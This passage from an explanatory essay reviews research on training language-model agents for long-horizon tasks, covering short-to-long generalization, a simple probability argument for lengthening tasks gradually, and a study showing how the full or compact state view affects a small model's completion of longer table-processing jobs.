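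*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports in its summary that training became more stable when researchers let agents use actions that bundled several steps, or divided the goal into subgoals. Agents also did better at Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Those that had trained on shorter tasks could often do longer ones with no further training.

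These results suggest that training directly on long tasks is difficult, as Cotra feared, but that training on short tasks can replace some of it, as Kokotajlo expected. But training on short tasks is more likely to carry over when a puzzle only gets longer and its rules stay the same. A month of research may require skills that never come up in an hour of it, such as deciding when to abandon an approach.

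*h1* (2025) explains mathematically why training on short tasks first helps. Suppose a model gets each step right half the time and receives a reward only if every step is right. It earns a reward on one in 16 attempts at a four-step task but only one in 65,536 at a 16-step task, so the longer task gives it almost nothing to learn from. If training on short tasks raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will complete 16 steps 44% of the time. In the paper's simplified model, gradually lengthening the tasks reduces the number of attempts needed by a factor that grows exponentially with length.

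*h1* builds long tasks by linking existing short problems so that each depends on earlier results. Developers therefore don't need real month-long projects to begin this kind of training. But the paper's mathematical model assumes that part of the skill needed at a given depth improves only through training at that depth, so the training still has to reach long chains.

Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, found a case where generalization failed. They trained a small model (1.7 billion parameters) on four-step table-processing jobs, then gave it longer ones. The model saw either the contents of every table produced so far (the full view) or only the contents needed for the next step (the compact view).

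| Length of job | Completed with the full view | Completed with the compact view |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 20 of 20 | |
| 8 steps | 5 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 16 steps | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The model had apparently learned the individual steps well enough for the longer jobs, but couldn't pick out the relevant information as the tables accumulated. Results with the compact view overstate what a scaffold could do, because the software that selected the contents already had the correct next step. Larger models needed less help. One with 27 billion parameters and no special training completed 16 of 20 sixteen-step jobs with the full view.

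Training with a helpful scaffold can also make a model dependent on it. When Nie and colleagues trained the small model on sixteen-step jobs using only the compact view, it completed all 50 test jobs in that view and none in the full view. Two repeat training runs gave the same result. That model's measured horizon would therefore depend heavily on which view the scaffold provided.
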